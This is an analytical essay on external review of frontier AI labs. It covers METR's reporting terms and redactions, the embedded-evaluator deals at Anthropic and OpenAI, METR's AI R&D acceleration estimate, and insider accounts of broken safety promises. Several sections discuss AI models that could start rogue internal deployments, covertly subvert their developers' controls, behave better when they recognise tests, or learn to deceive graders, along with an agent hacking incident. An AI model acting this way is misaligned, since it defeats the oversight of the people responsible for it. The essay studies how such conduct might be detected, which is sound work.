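- **Silent exit:** A company could withdraw, without the public knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- **Redactions:** Companies could remove or anonymize information about themselves. METR noted this in the report only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it seldom pushed back.
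- **Unflattering claims:** METR sometimes left out a criticism if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- **Comparisons:** METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR said its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this had influenced the exercise's design and the decisions it made along the way. It stood by its conclusions. But because it avoided comparing companies, readers can't easily tell which one most needs to improve, only that rogue deployments were plausible across the industry.

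### How silent exit can mislead readers

Suppose ten labs agree to a review and five of them have a serious problem. The evaluator finds the problem at four, and all four withdraw silently. The other six get favorable reports. Readers see that six labs were reviewed and all six passed, although half of the original ten had a serious problem.

Readers would still learn something about a lab from a favorable report, because only one of the six labs with published reports (17%) has a problem, compared with five of the ten that started (50%). But they would get far too good an impression of the industry, and they couldn't distinguish the four labs that left from labs that never took part.

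Labs' option to leave can also weaken the published reports. If the evaluator persuades two of the four labs to stay by softening its findings, readers will see eight favorable reports, and three of those eight labs, or 38%, will have a serious problem. METR did not describe doing anything this serious. It described the claims it left out as weak or marginal, but readers can't check that without knowing what the claims were.

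METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report names the four companies that took part, but readers can't tell from it whether a fifth started and left. METR's list of its evaluations raises a similar question because it contains no report on an xAI model, though METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access. The absence may mean nothing, since METR also uses such access for research and engineering.

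An evaluator can largely solve this problem by announcing each review when it begins. In the example, readers would then know that four labs had dropped out. Even if one of the labs without a problem also left, perhaps to save money, four of the five labs that left would have a serious problem. Leaving would look so suspicious that a lab with a moderately bad result might prefer to stay and let the evaluator publish it.

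Anthropic accepted a version of this arrangement in 2026. It could veto METR's March and May reviews, though it did not. It also let METR tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the risk reports, so outsiders could have noticed if a review never appeared. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, reviewers in a full external review have more freedom. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

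## Evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organization but works inside a lab, with access close to that of an employee. Until 2026, outside evaluators usually saw a model when it was finished or nearly finished, or reviewed an argument the lab had already written. By then, the lab's staff might have been using the model for months. Evaluators asked to work inside labs because some of the most serious risks can arise during those months.

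### Why a test before release can come too late

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what evaluators can miss if they test only the final checkpoint. A model with goals its developers did not intend could do harm during internal deployment, for example by starting a rogue deployment or corrupting the training of its successor. Some risks also depend on how the company handles the model, and an evaluator with only API access can't find out whether the company monitors every internal use or how staff respond to alarming behavior. A model that recognizes a release test may also behave better in the test than in ordinary use.

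Apollo cites as an example a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. METR investigated the incident afterwards, but an investigator can do that only if someone has noticed that something went wrong.

Apollo has a stake in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the post. Its point about timing is still sound, because a check just before public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model could do during training or internal use.

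### What the companies pledged

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favor of slowing AI development. He proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge and then attacks it.

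On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the pledge as a commitment to employee-level access.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their open letter cites similar calls by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They said an evaluating organization should not belong to a frontier lab, do other significant business with it, or accept any reward that depends on what it finds. They also wanted each lab to have several evaluators, free to publish their disagreements with one another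 and with the lab's staff.

The letter came out before Anthropic or OpenAI had announced detailed terms, so readers can use it as a standard that neither company wrote.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

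Anthropic wants evaluators to see information it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and to report their reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16:

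- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run, and can examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring data.
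- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, is the fourth assessor.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had already found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR and OpenAI plan a further assessment of it.

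| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, with a different focus for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | A first phase, which lasts four months for Apollo |
| Access | Nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | What each assessment needs, such as checkpoints, source code and training data |
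| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, and OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, though in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Use of what staff say | METR drew on about 15 interviews for its November report | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent confirmation |
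| Payment | None, apart from free tokens | METR takes no cash from labs but accepts tokens |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't fulfill Altman's pledge. The main difference is that OpenAI's assessors have access only to what their assessment needs, whereas an employee who notices something odd in one project can often ask about it in another. METR, for instance, will study a single training run, so even if it finds nothing wrong, a model in another run could have misbehaved.

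Apollo's terms also limit how it can use what OpenAI's staff tell it. If an employee mentions a problem, Apollo can't publish the information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it another way. This rule protects readers from rumor, and a formal attestation is stronger evidence than a casual remark because OpenAI can be held to it. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over information that may embarrass it. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI declined to attest to something and how this limits its conclusions.

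An employee may also hesitate to raise a problem. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about their communication with METR. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms of the November agreements unacceptable.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but helping a lab improve its training is a different job from telling the public whether the training was safe.

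### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the best test so far of what deep access can achieve. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). If models help build better models, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

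METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

The work began two months before Anthropic announced its arrangement for six METR staff. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, which seems broader than the narrow redactions it described in October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

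Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

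METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

METR's access clearly changed the timeline. Anthropic disclosed when its unreleased models became available to most employees, so METR could plot them alongside the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still believe that Anthropic had made one jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that belief much harder to defend.

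METR also tried to work out what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try many more ideas, which would once have taken a day or two each to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

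In informal Slack polls, employees' average estimate was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the company's computers to run them.

The estimate of 80% is open to challenge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below 50% once the growth in computing for research is taken into account. One model that Tadepalli uses is:

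rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI doubled the effective amount of research labor and nothing else changed, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If Anthropic also doubled its research computing, progress would be twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. AI would then be an indirect cause of the extra computing too, so the dispute is partly about definitions. But the answer also depends on how Anthropic does research, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to compare the explanations.

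### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR could not describe publicly included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and readers can't judge whether it applies to every redaction. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

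When an evaluator publishes a conclusion without the evidence, readers have to rely on its judgment, so its accuracy limits how much the conclusion alone should change their minds, however strong the evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of a conclusion. A reader who thought the conclusion 50% likely would move to 95% after seeing the evidence. But if METR reaches conclusions like this 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, the published conclusion has a likelihood ratio of only 4, and a reader who sees nothing else would move to 80%.

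The real evidence was also less clear than in that example. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

The main conclusion also did not clearly go against Anthropic's interests. Rapid progress raises safety concerns but attracts investors, and Anthropic had just told prospective investors that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its progress. A finding that the company would have preferred to keep quiet would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

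### The check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more powerful. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR reached a conclusion.

Labs often say they take safety seriously, and the share of computing power they devote to safety work is one of the few figures evaluators could use to test that claim. A large safety team can still have too little computing power to run its experiments. Evaluators need inside access to measure this share, because outsiders can't work it out from a released model or a system card.

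Anthropic may have dropped the check because the information was commercially sensitive or because the result would have been embarrassing. If, to use invented numbers, 30% of labs with a good record and 60% of labs with a poor one would drop such a check, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. A reader who started at even odds that Anthropic had a good record should then lower that probability to 33%. A reader who thinks nearly all labs would protect such information should lower it less.

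Readers can make this judgment only because METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had dropped the check. A company could have withdrawn from METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report without the public knowing. Still, nobody outside Anthropic knows how it divides its computing power, and METR had no way to make Anthropic go through with the check.

### The public and private versions of a risk report

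On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report Anthropic had released in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, and Brinsa describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied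 a factor of 1.97.

The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, so it would be hard to call false, but it left out the company's doubt. Someone who read "not yet" would probably have thought Anthropic was safely under the limit, when the company thought it plausible that it was over. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders could not have discovered the problem from the public document alone.

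Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from METR's review but let readers see it. This counts in the company's favor and makes the review better evidence of METR's independence than the main assessment is. But the correction came late, as readers learned of Anthropic's doubts only in November, almost four months after the date of the models in question, and the company had newer models by then.

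By November, the threshold was in dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. The company's progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in computing or other inputs.

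Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reads the public report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of METR's period, the current pace could be double METR's baseline and still fall short of the policy's threshold.

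### Apollo's plan to test specific claims

METR's assessment asked an open question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different method, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute particular safety claims. Apollo wants to focus on subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

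- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- Someone would detect the model's reasoning if it planned subversion.

Apollo will assess versions of these claims at OpenAI. In the first stage, it will have access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged. It can also talk to researchers and run its own tests.

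An advantage of this method is that both sides know beforehand what would count against the company. A single confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim. Confirming the claim is much harder, because evaluators would need records of all internal use and a reliable way to recognize an attempt.

The third claim therefore depends on the fourth. Suppose a model made k attempts at subversion, and Apollo examined a random share s of the records and recognized a share d of the attempts it came across. If the attempts were independent, then:

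chance of finding nothing = (1 − s × d)^k

If the model made five attempts, and Apollo examined half the records and recognized 90% of the attempts in them, it would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing. An empty search would be strong evidence against five attempts, with a likelihood ratio of about 20. If Apollo recognized only 20% of the attempts in those records, it would have a 59% chance of finding nothing, and the ratio would be about 1.7. Apollo should therefore find out how well it can detect subversive reasoning before it draws conclusions from clean records.

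Evaluation awareness makes the second claim harder to verify, since a model might behave well because it recognized the tests. Access to training records can help. For example, if the records show that training rewarded a model for deceiving its graders, evaluators would have a reason to distrust its good behavior in tests.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) questions in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* whether the field is ready for this kind of verification. She argues that companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators act like scientists, who come up with hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

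Apollo's four claims partly answer the first objection, because Apollo wrote them itself instead of waiting for companies to be precise. They don't answer the second, because an evaluator that checks four claims about subversion may never ask how a lab divides its computing power or whether its staff are ignoring warnings. A lab could satisfy all four and still have poor defenses against theft. OpenAI's agreements include a little of both methods, since METR can choose what to look for within its one training run.

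Cotra also thinks that published evidence would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If METR had to explain its evidence and methods in every report, readers could tell whether it had done a good job, and a lab would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. She said METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came close to this ideal. METR published its methods, though not its code or the instructions it gave to AI models, and Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as her own. Six weeks later, METR published its Anthropic assessment, with redactions that made it impossible for outside readers to interpret the evidence that well.

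### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges argued against relying on METR in an article published a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The article calls METR professional and candid but too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to be a meaningful check on the company.

The first complaint is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from an audit of Anthropic.

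The second is about money. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens, the main product the labs sell. METR acknowledges on its website that companies have provided tokens, which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Gyges also traces an indirect link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

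METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has no legal authority, so Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, even though social ties and shared funders could make it reluctant to think badly of the company. In November it said that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold that the company had publicly said it was below. METR also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. This precaution was useful but milder than what Gyges would want, since an accounting firm might have removed the person from the team.

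The free tokens are not a reward for particular findings, so they don't clearly break the conditions in the evaluators' open letter. But METR needs tokens and access for much of its work, and a lab that dislikes its conclusions could offer less of both. METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's team of two and a half people can study one question in depth over 11 weeks, but it can't follow everything that happens at a company of thousands. Amodei wrote that evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and assess training, which is closer to that broader task.

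The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Both kinds of inspector see internal records and talk to staff every day. But bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't lawfully refuse to show them its books. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could report this but could not demand the data. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment, which METR has no power to do.

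Financial auditors are a closer comparison, since the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Auditors still have some authority, because the law requires many companies to have their accounts audited, and firing an auditor looks suspicious. They also work to common standards and must follow rules on independence. AI evaluators have no such standards yet, which is why Cotra wants them to concentrate on producing evidence first.

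Using several evaluators could help, provided they don't all share the same friends and funders. Anthropic has other evaluators besides METR, but they see less and can publish less, so they are poorly placed to notice something METR missed. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. METR had excellent access for its November assessment, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the analysis that mattered most.

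### What the White House accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside review beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which also signed it. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

Cotra points out that the industry still lacks shared standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor may therefore have to judge a lab against its own rules, which may be much less strict than another lab's.

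The pledge also allows very different kinds of review. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of meeting the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A much lighter review might also satisfy the accord. To judge a company's outside audit, readers will need to see its terms, including who pays, what the auditor can examine and what the company can remove from the report.

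## What only employees, courts and regulators bring to light

Anthropic dropped METR's check on computing power, so outsiders still have no figure for how much of it the company's safety teams get. Outsiders find it just as hard to learn whether a safety objection ever delayed a launch, whether staff skipped a required review, and what departing employees are allowed to say. Most of what the public knows about these practices comes from people who worked at the labs, including the leaks about GPT-4o and o3. Courts and regulators, which can compel evidence, have recently begun to add to it.

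### OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the six sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. That disagreement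 makes it less likely that they coordinated their story. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, gave estimates of the shortfall from four people who had worked on or closely with the team. They said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for work that made money.

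The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that got 2% in its first year was on schedule. But once OpenAI disbanded the team, it could keep the promise only by counting safety work elsewhere in the company.

The two percentages also have different bases. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's total, which has probably grown since then. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the 2023 amount, still below the 5% a year that an even split would require. There is therefore strong evidence that the team got far less than people would have expected from the announcement, but only OpenAI's records could show exactly how much less.

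### What departing employees could say

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (company shares they had already earned) or both. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Those who refused would lose their equity, and the company could take it back from those who signed but later criticized OpenAI or even acknowledged that the clause existed.

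OpenAI had made no specific public promise about these terms, but they gave former employees a financial reason to keep quiet about problems they knew of. This weakened the evidence that OpenAI was keeping the promises it had made. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. Altman replied on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already changing its exit paperwork. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. His signature made it harder to believe that he hadn't known, though he may have signed the documents without reading them closely. OpenAI later released former employees from the clause.

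In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule prohibits companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

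### A safety review that Microsoft skipped

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before release. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model. After the article came out, it acknowledged that some of the test had used the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

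The New Yorker later reported what OpenAI's directors knew. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the episode, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said of the missed review, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

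According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers published an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day. The promises at issue were that staff could disagree openly about safety and that outside evaluators could work inside the company.

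OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

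Both accounts could be partly true. Staff can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the messages, the policy as staff understood it, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar cases. OpenAI has most of this evidence, although METR has copies of whatever the researchers sent it.

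A similar dispute followed when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in 2024. He said he had removed sensitive material from a planning document before sharing it with outside researchers, and he believed his memo about the company's poor security had contributed to his firing. thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side and that OpenAI had not responded to it. The similarity suggests that OpenAI's limits on sharing were stricter than some of its researchers expected, but it isn't evidence of the company's motives.

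The researchers also wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Outsiders can't easily check this, because frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it.

### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. He was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He gave up his equity to leave, Mills reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her.

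Anthropic presents itself as a company that puts safety first, and one resignation cannot refute such a broad claim. The response from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was more informative because he still worked there. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

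David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, left the company after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay published on October 3. He wrote that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough".

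Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) reports that he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone can assess that argument without trusting him, but his statement that the company's "culture is broken" depends much more on what he saw there. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

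Resignations alone are ambiguous, because people also leave for money, family or a better job. When several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many shared his concerns but that he could not speak for all of them. Departing employees' accounts of specific events are more useful than the number of departures.

### How to weigh an insider's account

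Readers can judge such accounts by who gives them, what records support them, how many people independently agree, what each side stands to gain, and what the company admits.

A named source risks their reputation, and others can question them or check whether they were in a position to know. With an anonymous source, readers have to trust that the reporter questioned the source and made that check. But when a company can take back its former employees' savings, anonymity is a sensible precaution and doesn't mean the story is weak.

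Documents are usually better evidence than memories, especially documents written before the dispute began. OpenAI's exit agreements proved that the terms existed, which ten people's recollections could not have done. A document can still mislead if the person who leaked it left out others that explain it.

The number of sources matters only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each source is three times as likely to report a broken promise if the promise was broken than if it wasn't. Six independent sources would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3^6, or 729. If all six were repeating what one colleague had told them, the ratio would be only 3, and a reader who began at 50% should move to 75% instead of almost 100%. Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may include some of the same people, so readers can't assume they are ten different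 people.

Two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files" in 2025, drawing on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts, according to Fortune (2025). Such a compilation helps readers find patterns, but it can also make a claim look better supported than it is, because repeating a newspaper's claim adds no new evidence.

Accounts from both sides can be biased. Dismissed employees may want to defend their reputations, and companies want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. People who give up equity in order to speak are probably sincere, but they can still be mistaken.

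A company's admission is the strongest evidence, because a company has strong reason to deny a damaging story that is false. A denial is much weaker evidence, since the company may later reverse it, as Microsoft did.

| Case | Named sources | Records made public | Response | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing power | Leike, on the shortage but not the percentage | The promise, but no usage records | OpenAI gave no reply in 2024 and disputed part of the story in 2026 | The team very probably got far less than 20% |
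| Exit terms | Kokotajlo and others | The agreements | Altman confirmed the terms but said he hadn't known | The terms existed |
| Test in India | Kokotajlo, Hilton | None | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Microsoft skipped the review |
| October 2026 dismissals | All three researchers | Their letter, but not OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI confirmed the firings and disputes the motive | The reason is unresolved |
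| Coxon's resignation | Coxon | None | A senior colleague agreed with him | Serious concern inside Anthropic |
| Robinson's resignation | Robinson | None | OpenAI says it keeps improving | An informed critic's judgment of the culture |

### Why silence proves little

The more likely a lab's employees would be to report a broken promise, the more strongly their silence suggests that the lab kept it. If each employee decides independently whether to speak, the calculation is the same as for interviews that reveal no contradiction.

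Suppose 25 people would know about a breach, about as many as worked on Superalignment. If speaking up could cost them their equity and each has a 1% chance of doing so, there is a 78% chance that nobody reports the breach. A reader who was 50% confident that there was no breach would then be only 56% confident after hearing nothing. If speaking up were safe and each person had a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody reports the breach would be below 0.4%, and the same reader would be more than 99% confident after hearing nothing.

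The numbers are only illustrative because, in practice, employees influence one another. A dismissal can frighten a whole team, and seeing a colleague speak up without being punished may encourage others to do the same.

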